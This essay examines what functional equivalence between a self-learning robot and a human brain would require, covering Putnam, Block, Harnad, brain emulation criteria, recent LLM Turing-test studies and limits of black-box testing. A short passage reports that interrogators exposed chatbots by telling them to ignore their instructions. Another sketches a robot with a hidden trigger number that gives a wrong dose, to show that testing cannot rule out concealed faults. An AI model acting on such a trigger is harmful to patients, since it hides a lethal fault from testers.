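# Could a self-learning robot be functionally equivalent to a human brain, and what would count as equivalence?

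## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Two systems are functionally equivalent if they do the same thing, whatever they are made of. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers have asked whether a machine could be functionally equivalent to a human brain. The most serious candidate is a learning robot, a machine that has a body and changes its later behaviour in response to what happens to it, because human brains do that too.

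Suppose a firm built a robot twenty years ago, the robot has been learning ever since, and the firm now claims that it does everything a human brain does. More data about the robot would not help anyone judge this claim until the firm says more precisely what it means. A human brain holds conversations and plans holidays, but it also sets the pace of breathing, triggers the release of hormones and falls asleep. If "everything" covers only conversation and skilled work, the robot may well qualify, but if it includes releasing hormones, the robot has probably failed from the start. "A human brain" could mean the brain of some adult or that of one particular woman, in which case the robot has to answer questions about her childhood as she would. The firm would also have to say whether the claim covers only ordinary working days or also fever, grief and three nights without sleep, and how large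 a difference between robot and brain is small enough to ignore.

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they do the same thing at a stated level of detail, over a stated range of conditions and within a stated tolerance, meaning the largest difference that can be ignored. The firm needs to state all three before evidence can count for or against its claim.

The answer matters for moral status, because people may owe something to a machine that matches a brain in the right respects. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, called this problem the "civil rights of robots". The answer also matters for responsibility, because someone has to answer for what the robot does after twenty years of learning, whether the firm, the owner or conceivably the robot itself.

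### States, inputs and update rules

A vague word like "does" becomes easier to handle with a little notation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on the prospects for copying brains into software, describe a changing system with two equations:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, meaning everything inside it that affects what it will do next. The input I is whatever reaches the system from outside. The update rule f takes the present state and the input and gives the next state. The rule g determines the output O for each state.

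For example, a thermostat that adapts to its owner could have a state consisting of two numbers, the latest room temperature and a target. The thermostat receives a temperature reading every minute and an occasional turn of the dial. The update rule stores each new reading and, whenever the owner turns the dial, moves the target halfway towards the requested temperature. The output rule switches the heating on if the reading is below the target and off otherwise.

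Suppose the target starts at 18 degrees and the room is at 19.5, so the heating stays off. The owner feels cold and turns the dial to 22, which moves the target to 20 and turns the heating on. The next evening the owner sets the dial to 22 again, and the target moves to 21. On the third evening the room is at 19.5, and the heating comes on without anyone touching the dial. The same reading now has a different effect, although f and g have not changed, because everything the thermostat has learned is stored in one number of its state, the target.

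A self-learning robot can still have a fixed description. If it rewrites its own program, the program becomes part of x, and f becomes the unchanging way the hardware carries out whatever program is there.

The notation also distinguishes systems that merely have the same f and g from those that are also in the same state. Two thermostats from one production line have the same f and g, but after a month with different owners they have different states and heat their rooms differently. Putnam similarly observed that two people can obey the same psychological laws and still behave differently after similar childhoods, partly because such laws are only statistical and partly because crucial parameters differ from person to person. The firm's robot might therefore match human beings in general without matching any particular person.

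### The brain in the same terms

A brain also fits this description, but its state is vastly larger. Its main signalling cells are neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, and an adult human brain has about 86 billion of them. Neurons influence one another mostly at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one cell makes a pulse in the next more likely or less likely. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) quotes the vision scientist David Marr's estimate that there are roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 860 trillion connections, though this figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The brain can also change its own connections and responses, a capacity called plasticity. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear as a person learns, develops or recovers from injury.

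| | Adapting thermostat | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| State x | Latest reading and target | Activity of the neurons, strength of the synapses, chemical conditions |
| Input I | Temperature, turns of the dial | Signals from the senses and the rest of the body |
| Update rule f | Store the reading, shift the target | How cells respond to signals and how synapses change |
| Output O | Heating on or off | Signals to muscles and glands |

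The entries for the brain are short because nobody can yet write them out in full. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that one might be able to reproduce a brain without understanding it as a whole. Their hypothesis is that a database of all the necessary low-level facts, plus the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next, would be enough, even if the people who compiled it didn't know how the parts produce intelligence. Much depends on which facts are necessary. Cao points to brain activity beyond the all-or-nothing pulses of neurons, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide through tissue and the work of astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that help to regulate synapses. Any such activity that alters what the brain does next belongs in x, even if including it makes the engineering harder.

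Cao holds that plasticity cannot be ignored over the periods in which people learn and remember. Cao allows that it can perhaps be ignored over a few hundred milliseconds, though even then it can matter for adaptation and stability. Cao also proposes counting a unit's changes to its own state among its outputs, because those changes alter how it will respond later. That seems right for a claim about a robot with a twenty-year history, where the slow changes matter most.

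### Function as causal role

In this debate, a thing's function is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes within the system it belongs to, rather than its purpose, as in everyday speech. Block (2007) illustrates the idea in *What Is Functionalism?* with a drinks machine that has two states, S1 and S2, and sells a Coke for ten cents. In S1, a dime releases a Coke, while a nickel releases nothing and moves the machine into S2. In S2, another nickel releases a Coke and moves the machine back to S1.

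S2 is the state that the machine enters when it receives a nickel in S1, and in which one more nickel releases a drink. Physically, S2 could be a raised lever or a charged capacitor. Block notes that S1 and S2 can have any nature, provided they connect to each other and to the coins and drinks in this way.

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain, a belief or a desire is its role in the system, not its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain.

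Functionalism differs from two older views. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, so a creature without the right kind of nervous system could not feel pain. Behaviourists tried to define mental states as dispositions to behave, without mentioning inner states. Block credits Putnam with the most damaging case against behaviourism, a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have every behavioural disposition of people who do not. Behaviourists cannot distinguish the two groups, though only the actors are in pain. Functionalists can, because they define pain partly by its relations to other inner states, such as the desire to hide it.

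Putnam developed functionalism in a series of papers in the 1960s, and learning was part of it early on. One objection at the time was that a robot only plays back its programmer's cleverness, as a gramophone plays back music. Putnam replied that this overlooks robots that learn. He imagined one that starts out as helpless as a newborn, grows up among humans and eventually invents a joke. The programmer made a system able to produce new jokes, but did not write this one and could not have foreseen it. A robot with only a library of stored routines could not share a human psychology, and Hensel, in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, takes it as obvious that only a learning robot could.

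The best-known statement is *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), first published in 1967, which proposed the hypothesis that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Putnam described organisms with a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of state and sensory input. The table is similar to f and g, but probabilistic rather than deterministic. He thought an organism capable of pain would need sensors that register damage, and that its table would probably have to include something like an order of preferences and an ability to learn from experience.

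In Hensel's reading, Putnam spent most of the 1960s arguing that the mind-body problem was a tangle of language and logic, asserted full functionalism only from 1967, and was criticising it by 1973. In the 1964 paper he concluded that we have to decide whether a robot is conscious and can't discover it, but by 1967 he thought it was a question of fact.

Functionalism is a theory of what mental states are, whereas the firm's claim of functional equivalence is about a relation between two systems. An engineer could in principle establish that equivalence while rejecting functionalism, holding that the robot does all that the brain does but feels nothing. Conversely, functionalism could be true even if this particular robot were a poor match for a brain. Functionalism becomes relevant when someone wants to infer from the equivalence that the robot has a mind.

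### The same role in different materials

If a mental state is defined by its role, the same kind of mental state may be able to occur in physically different kinds of system. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Ordinary functional objects such as mousetraps also come in many designs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) draws the parallel with memory: if memory is essentially the storing of information for later use, then anything that does this is a memory.

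Putnam used the idea against the identity theory. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then the same state must be possible in the brain of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus, and must never occur in a creature that cannot feel pain. The identity theorist has to say the same about every other psychological state, so the theory would fail if even one, perhaps hunger, had a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one state differs in this way. He granted that evolution might have arrived at the same solution twice, as it nearly did with the eye, but thought this was a lot to assume.

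There may also be cases within a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes work on plasticity showing that different neural structures can come to serve the same psychological function after injury or during development. The entry also distinguishes the claim that different materials do play the same role from the claim that they could. The firm needs an actual case in silicon and metal, which octopuses do not provide.

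The case for multiple realizability is weaker today than Putnam supposed, though it is not lost. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* cites several recent authors who doubt that the phenomenon is as widespread as philosophers assumed. One of their objections, which Bechtel and Mundale make in a 1999 paper that Cao discusses, is that philosophers describe pain coarsely but brains in fine detail, and are then surprised that one pain goes with many brain states. Human and octopus brains have much in common when described coarsely, and at a fine level of detail human and octopus pain probably differ too.

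Cao's own objection is that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. A mousetrap has one simple job, so many things can be mousetraps. The brain's information processing is entangled with its metabolism, and the more of these entangled functions a substitute has to reproduce, the fewer materials can do the job. This objection is much stronger against a robot that has to match a brain in fine detail and in all its capacities than against one that has to match a few specific capacities under restricted conditions. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about the more limited match.

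Equivalence defined by machine tables can also be too easy to satisfy, as Putnam recognised. One physical system can satisfy many tables at once, and everything satisfies at least one under some description. A very coarse table might cover the robot, a brain and a vending machine. Saying that they have the same functional organisation is therefore uninformative unless we specify which table they share.

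### Simulation and emulation

A machine can produce the right outputs in more than one way. For example, a phone can run a 1980s video game as a remake or through an emulator. For a remake, a programmer studies the old game and writes new code that puts the same things on the screen. An emulator is a program that reproduces the old console's processor and memory step by step and runs the original code on them. The two versions may look the same to the player for ten levels. If the remake's programmer never reached the eleventh, the remake shows whatever the programmer guessed was there, while the emulator reproduces a bug from the original game.

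In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the remake is a simulation, which mimics the outward results, and the other version is an emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They define both terms with equations. A second system, with state X, update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs within a tolerance when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the first if F is the same as the first system's update rule, f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A remake that matched the old game's outputs on every level would still be only a simulation, because it would produce them with a different update rule.

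The phrase "at some suitable level" matters here too, because how much detail an emulator needs depends on what it has to reproduce. A console emulator reproduces what the processor does to the stored bits but leaves out the voltages inside the chips, which make no difference to the game. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that an emulator may have to model the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Nobody has yet established which details of a brain an emulation would have to include and which it could leave out.

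## Deciding what has to match, and how closely

The firm should settle every part of its claim before anyone tests the robot. Otherwise it can wait for the results and choose whichever reading the robot satisfies.

### Whose brain, which signals and for how long

A robot that only has to match human beings in general may prefer either tea or coffee, but one that has to match a particular person, Ruth, must share her preference. A claim that the robot matches Ruth also needs a date, because her brain at seventy differs from her brain at forty.

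The judge also has to decide which inputs and outputs count. Typed text captures only a small part of what a person does. Speech adds tone of voice and hesitation, and a whole body adds posture, grip and the ability to find a light switch in the dark. Even typing takes hands as well as a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not of the entire body. That is plausible for conversation, but less so if the firm also wants hormones, appetite or the course of a fever to match, because these depend heavily on other organs.

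The length of the test matters most for a machine that learns. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, grade brain models by their learning horizon, which runs from no learning, through seconds and days, to years. A robot could learn a visitor's name, use it all afternoon and forget it within a week, and a test that lasted only the afternoon would miss that failure.

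### The same answers or the same procedure

Even a robot with the right outputs on every channel may produce them differently from a brain. Cognitive scientists speak of weak equivalence when two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, and of strong equivalence when they also get there by the same steps. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes the distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and applies it to a computer that receives the numbers 1 to 6 and prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this follows the rule

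(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

The product is zero for the first five numbers and 120 for the sixth. Another program calculates the same product, then adds 2n − n instead of n. Both print 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, and they always give the same output for the same number, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because only the second program calculates 2n along the way.

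Buller calls two weakly equivalent procedures strongly equivalent if their intermediate states can be paired one to one so that, whenever a system running the first procedure would go from state A to state B, the same system running the second would go from the state paired with A to the state paired with B. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation has a similar requirement for update rules.

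A third program might print back whatever number it receives. Its output matches that of the other two up to 5 but is wrong at 6. Anyone who stopped testing at 5 would wrongly conclude that all three are weakly equivalent.

Behavioural equivalence is also called weak equivalence, and internal equivalence is also called strong equivalence. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* describes three levels at which an intelligent system is organised: its biology or physics, the symbols it manipulates, and what it knows and wants. For Pylyshyn, strong equivalence concerns the symbol level and requires the steps of the program to match, so two machines with quite different chips can have it. But some human behaviour is explained by biology. One of Pylyshyn's examples is that people react more slowly after drinking alcohol. A robot could run exactly the same program as Ruth without slowing down as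 she would after two glasses of wine. If the firm's claim covers drunkenness or fever, the match has to go deeper than the program, and internal equivalence can then mean a match between neurons or even molecules.

The standard for behavioural equivalence depends on what counts as an output. Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Sternberg in which people saw a list of up to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but they were no quicker when the digit came early. This suggests that they searched the whole list even after finding the digit. A robot that stopped searching as soon as it found the digit would give the same answers, but it would be quicker when the digit came early. If response times count as outputs, the robot would not be even behaviourally equivalent.

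### Harnad's hierarchy of tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, treats this test as one step in a hierarchy.

Harnad places what he calls toy models, or t1, below the hierarchy proper. These reproduce a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess. He thinks we learn little about minds from success with a fragment, because there are always more ways to produce part of what a system does than to produce all of it.

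T2 is a strict form of the written test. The machine has to correspond as a human pen pal could, with many different people and for a lifetime if need be. Harnad thinks that fooling 70 per cent of people in a single evening is scientifically meaningless.

T3 adds everything a person can do in the world with a body. Harnad includes these abilities partly because people do much more than write, so a test of writing alone covers only a fragment of what they can do. He also suspects that writing depends on the other abilities. For example, a correspondent could enclose a blue object with a letter and ask for comments on it, and a computer without senses could not perceive the object. He also draws on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could pass T2 without understanding a word, which Harnad accepts for candidates that are only programs.

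T4 adds the workings inside the body. Harnad admits that the boundary between T3 and T4 is blurred. He counts facial expression as part of T3, and arguably blushing, heart rate and pupil dilation. A T3 robot could still differ from us in whether it bleeds when cut, in the electrical activity measurable at the scalp, or in whether it loses its speech after a kick to the left side of the head but not the right. At T4 these differences disappear, though the parts may still be artificial. Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, allows synthetic neurons that work exactly as real ones do, and by 2001 he was imagining transplants between robots and people in both directions. T5 removes the last physical difference by requiring the machine to be made of the same kinds of molecules as a human being.

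Harnad thinks T3 is the right place to stop. He asks us to imagine learning that engineers built nine of our friends of forty years, three each to T3, T4 and T5. He expects us to agree that we couldn't safely deprive any of them of their civil rights, since nobody scans a friend's brain before crediting the friend with a mind. Facts about the brain may help engineers reach T3, and some brain chemical may even be necessary, but he would still judge the result by T3. He was a little less comfortable with T3 in 1994, when he conceded that feeding, surviving and reproducing, which are arguably among the things a body can do, might require the same molecules as the rest of life. He bet on T3 anyway, partly because we could never find out if it was not enough.

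This is a reasonable argument for using T3 to decide whether to treat something as having a mind, but other equivalence claims need other standards. A surgeon who wants to replace damaged brain tissue needs something like T4 for that tissue. A hospital that wants a robot to help on a ward needs much less than T3. A robot could also pass T3 with a different past and temperament from Ruth's, so the test is of little use to anyone who wants a copy of her.

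### Nine levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish human beings in general from one particular human being. Their list of success criteria is for models made by scanning a brain, but a firm that built its robot another way could still adopt the later levels as targets.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects in a brain at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
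| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
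| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, and acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Nothing runs until level 3, so the entries above it in the table are milestones rather than emulations. A level 3 model might be able to fall asleep and wake up but not hold a conversation.

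A level 4 model has human abilities but doesn't have to match any particular person. It must respond appropriately to its surroundings and be able to learn whatever people can learn, in both the short and long term. Level 5 requires most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. If that brain is Ruth's, her neighbour meets the requirements for level 4 but not level 5. For an emulated animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people familiar with the animal should be able to recognise it.

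Conversely, a copy of Ruth could keep her memories but be unable to form new ones. For an hour it might resemble her brain more than anyone else's, yet it would lack the learning capacity that level 4 requires. Sandberg and Bostrom place level 5 above level 4 and presumably intend it to include level 4's requirements, but a test of resemblance would not ensure that unless it ran long enough for learning to affect the result.

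The wording of level 5 is also ambiguous. The emulation has to be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". This could mean that the copy resembles Ruth's brain more than it resembles anyone else's, or that it resembles Ruth's brain more than anyone else's brain does. Suppose we could express differences in brain activity as a single number. The copy differs from Ruth by 40 and from her twin sister by 60, while the sisters differ from each other by 30. The copy passes on the first reading because it is closer to Ruth than to her sister, but fails on the second because the sister is closer to Ruth than the copy is. On either reading, the required accuracy depends on how similar other people are to Ruth, so a firm that claims level 5 should also state a tolerance.

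Levels 6a to 6c are closer to what most people would want to know. An emulation reaches 6a if, for example, it can do all the tasks of a job normally held by a human and other people accept it in that job. In the extreme case, its role is to be Ruth, and people who know her cannot tell its replies from hers. At 6b, the emulation has conscious experiences of the same kind as hers. At 6c, it would be rational for Ruth to care about the emulation's future as she cares about her own.

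Sandberg and Bostrom leave these three out of their main analysis because they consider them poorly understood and hard to measure. They also find it unclear how the three relate to one another and how far levels 4 and 5 would guarantee them. Their caution seems logically right to me, even for 6a, which sounds the most practical. A robot could do a nurse's job without being able to learn everything a human can, and an excellent emulation of Ruth could fail to meet 6a just because no school would employ it.

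Level 6b raises a different difficulty because it assumes that conscious experience is multiply realizable. Sandberg and Bostrom think that levels up to 6a need no strong metaphysical assumption of that kind. They suggest that even a perfect material copy of a brain might not reach 6c, though it would appear to meet every other criterion. An obvious reason for doubt is that the original Ruth could still be alive in the next room.

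Passing for Ruth among her friends is also weaker evidence of a copied brain than it sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and express their views, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

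### How much of the brain, and in how much detail

A firm that claims internal equivalence has to say how detailed the match is. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down through single neurons and chemical concentrations to quantum interactions. A coarse model is good enough only if large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of smaller-scale events, a property called scale separation. Computers have this property, so a console emulator can ignore voltages. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect the large-scale flow, so predicting that flow requires simulating them as well.

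What has to match in the brain, and how closely, is an open question. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the states or positions of protein complexes might matter, at least at first.

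Zanichelli and colleagues set a lower limit, which they call a minimal brain emulation. The project's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
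- Its neurons are at least point neurons, simplified cells without any spatial structure.
- It runs at the timescale of the neurons' pulses.

The project's documents define a "whole brain" differently. The website requires at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, while a version of the full paper requires at least 90 per cent of the neurons and sets no condition on volume. In a human brain, about 4.3 billion neurons could be missing under the website's definition and about 8.6 billion under the paper's. In either case, the missing neurons could include the small groups of cells that set the pace of breathing, so meeting a percentage threshold does not guarantee any particular function.

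Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model that meets all five requirements is not necessarily a faithful emulation, because faithfulness depends on how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. The website's list also omits plasticity, although the paper grades models on it separately. A model with frozen connections could therefore meet all five requirements and still be useless as evidence for a claim about a robot that learns.

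### How large a difference to allow

One way to set a tolerance is to measure how much people differ from one another. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint about AI assistants that take over parts of their users' thinking, does this for individual abilities. In Zhao's illustration, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, and this varies by 8 per cent between individuals. The machine then has to reach 0.92 × 75, or 69 per cent. Zhao also requires it to handle new inputs and to have internal representations that reflect the structure of the subject matter, which rules out a table of memorised answers.

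Zhao's threshold is only a minimum, so a machine with 99 per cent accuracy also passes. That is fine for a hospital robot, which can make fewer mistakes than the staff, but not for a copy of Ruth. If she forgets every third name, a copy that never forgets one is noticeably unlike her. Variation between people is also too loose a standard for copying one of them, because it could let the neighbour pass as Ruth. It is better to use how much Ruth herself varies from one occasion to the next.

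The tolerance should cover serious errors separately, because an average error rate doesn't show how severe the errors are. Two nurses may make the same number of mistakes in a year, but if one serves tea late and the other gives tenfold overdoses, no hospital would consider them equivalent.

### Writing the claim down

With these choices made, a claim of functional equivalence fits into one sentence:

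> Over [period] and in [conditions], [machine] responds to [inputs] with the same [outputs] as [whose brain], with an internal match at [level of detail, or none], learns [what] from the same experience, and differs by no more than [tolerance].

For a robot nurse, the firm might write:

> Over a year of day and night shifts on a general ward, the robot responds to speech, sights, touch and patients' records with the same speech, movements and written notes as a typical qualified nurse. Its internal workings do not have to match the nurse's. Over that year, it also learns about new patients, drugs and routines from the same instruction a nurse would get, and makes no more minor errors and no more serious errors than the nurse does.

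This is a claim of behavioural equivalence over a limited range. The robot can satisfy it while falling far short of T3 or level 4, because ward work doesn't require it to raise a child or learn the violin. To claim level 6a as well, the firm would have to add that patients and colleagues accept the robot as a nurse.

For a copy of Ruth, the sentence becomes much more demanding:

> Over the five years after the scan, at home, in company and in illness, the copy responds to sights, sounds and signals from the body with the same speech, movements and hormone release as Ruth's brain would have produced. It also matches her brain internally, at the level of individual neurons and synapses, and learns what she would have learned from the same experience. It differs from her by no more than she would vary if the same situation arose again.

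This is level 5 with a stated tolerance, and it includes the capacity to learn, which a test of resemblance might miss. It does not include the claim that the copy is conscious or that Ruth would survive as the copy, so a firm that wanted to sell her the copy as a way of living on would have to argue for both separately.

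## Testing whether behaviour matches

A judge can test the robot nurse without opening it, because the firm's claim covers only its behaviour. A judge of the copy of Ruth would eventually have to look inside, but could reject it before then if it acted unlike her. Turing's written test is the obvious place to start, since machines have now passed it.

### The imitation game

Turing based his test on a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, note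 that this prediction was not the criterion for passing. If it were, a machine could pass even if interrogators caught it in most games.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tried the game on large language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them hold a conversation. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 284 participants, psychology undergraduates in San Diego and paid online workers, took turns asking and answering. They played 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages. Jones and Bergen first released these five-minute results in 2025.

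Some of the models received little more than background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 per cent of the time if they guessed.

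| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in most games, so they could tell at least some machines from people. They did no better than chance against the two models with a persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

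The fifteen-minute results come from a repeat that Jones and Bergen ran with 205 new participants because five minutes might have been too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The conversations had a median of 22 messages, but the extra time didn't help the interrogators.

The result also holds outside English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026, with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they explicitly relied on it.

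A test this small can show that the judges didn't detect a difference between people and the model, but not that the two are equally convincing. Of the 33 judges who made up their minds, 17 were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35 and 68 per cent. To get positive evidence of equivalence, researchers would need to choose a margin in advance, say 45 to 55 per cent, and then run enough games for the whole range of uncertainty to fit inside it. That takes nearly 400 games even if the judges are right exactly half the time.

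### What a pass shows

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their results are good evidence of this for short written conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence that the machine behaves as people do. If interrogators had found GPT-4.5 and the humans indistinguishable, they would have chosen the model as the human about half the time. They chose it 73 per cent of the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the model in 73 per cent of those games.

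Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a lively person might regularly beat a shy one in the test. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model falls within the human range, but it would not support a firm's claim to have copied the shy person.

A better judge can also find differences that most people miss. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The human interrogators had judged 55 per cent of these pairs correctly. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78 per cent correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, judged 89 per cent correctly. GPTZero's accuracy on ELIZA was only 59 per cent, close to chance, because ELIZA isn't a language model. Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA every time, but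 its accuracy on the other machines fell from 96 to 59 per cent when they had a persona.

Hager and colleagues caution that the best automated judges are newer than the machines they judged and may have seen text from those machines in training. Even so, the conversations clearly contained differences that a judge could find. Whether such differences matter depends on how much difference the claim of equivalence allows. A statistical quirk in word choice is probably harmless in a nurse's written notes, but in a copy of Ruth it might be one of the things that make the copy unlike her.

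Results also depend on what judges are looking for. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61 per cent of interrogators' conversations included small talk, and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most successful when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried either. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read conversations without asking questions picked real group discussions over simulated ones 61 per cent of the time.

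All of these tests leave out most of what the firm has promised. None required the machines to lift a patient, notice a change in someone's breathing or remember on Thursday what a doctor said on Monday. Harnad's strict version of the written test would last a lifetime, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest games of an hour or more.

### Why more testing does not settle it

The firm might respond by running more tests, for longer and in more situations. This would make its claim more credible, but it could not prove that the robot's behaviour always matches.

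Suppose the robot is flawless until someone enters one particular six-digit patient number, after which it gives the wrong dose. There are a million possible numbers. A tester who enters 10,000 of them at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

of finding the fault, or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need about three million random tries. Going through the numbers in order would take at most a million, but only someone who already suspected a six-digit trigger would think of doing that.

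After 10,000 successful tries, the tester can still be fairly confident that the robot goes wrong on no more than 3 in every 10,000 entries of the kind tested. If the error rate were higher, a run of 10,000 without an error would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But this rate is an average over random entries, and the patient with the fatal number would get the wrong dose every time.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can choose a machine's inputs and observe its outputs but can't look inside. The machine is deterministic and has a finite number of states. Moore proved that for any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently under some further input. One such machine is a copy of the original with a counter that changes its behaviour as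 soon as the experiment is over.

A finite experiment can be decisive, however, if the experimenter knows the largest number of states the machine could have. In the simplest case, the experimenter compares the machine with a known one and can return both to their starting states after each try. If the two machines have N states in total, we can first group the states that give the same output. We then split any group whose members would give different outputs after some single input, then after some sequence of two inputs, three inputs and so on. If a round produces no split, no later round will produce one either. There can never be more than N groups, so the splitting must end within N − 1 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the machines will never give different outputs, so any difference between them must appear within N − 1 inputs.

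For example, a working keypad whose light always stays green needs only one state. A faulty keypad whose light turns red after one six-digit sequence needs seven, because it must track how many correct digits it has received, from none to six. Here N is 8, so any difference appears within seven inputs, and trying all ten million seven-digit sequences would be decisive. If the faulty keypad might have one more state, the test needs ten times as many sequences. If there is no limit on its states, no finite test is decisive, because the sequence that turns the light red could be longer than any the tester has tried.

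A brain may well have a finite number of relevant states, but far too many to test one by one. Even if each of its roughly 860 trillion synapses could only be strong or weak, the number of possible states would have about 260 trillion digits. Brains are also noisy, so a tester would have to repeat every input many times to learn how often each response occurs.

Learning also makes testing harder, because each test may change how the robot responds to the next one. The firm could perhaps restore the robot from a backup between tests, but it can't reset the nurse it is comparing the robot to. The judge also can't tell from outputs alone how many states a machine has. To put a limit on that number, the judge would have to measure the robot's memory or read its program, so even a decisive test of behaviour requires some knowledge of how the robot is built.

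### A machine that looks up every answer

Block, who used the drinks machine to explain functionalism, imagined another machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers store every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything both sides have written so far and sends the next line. The programmers could choose replies in the style of a particular person, such as an aunt.

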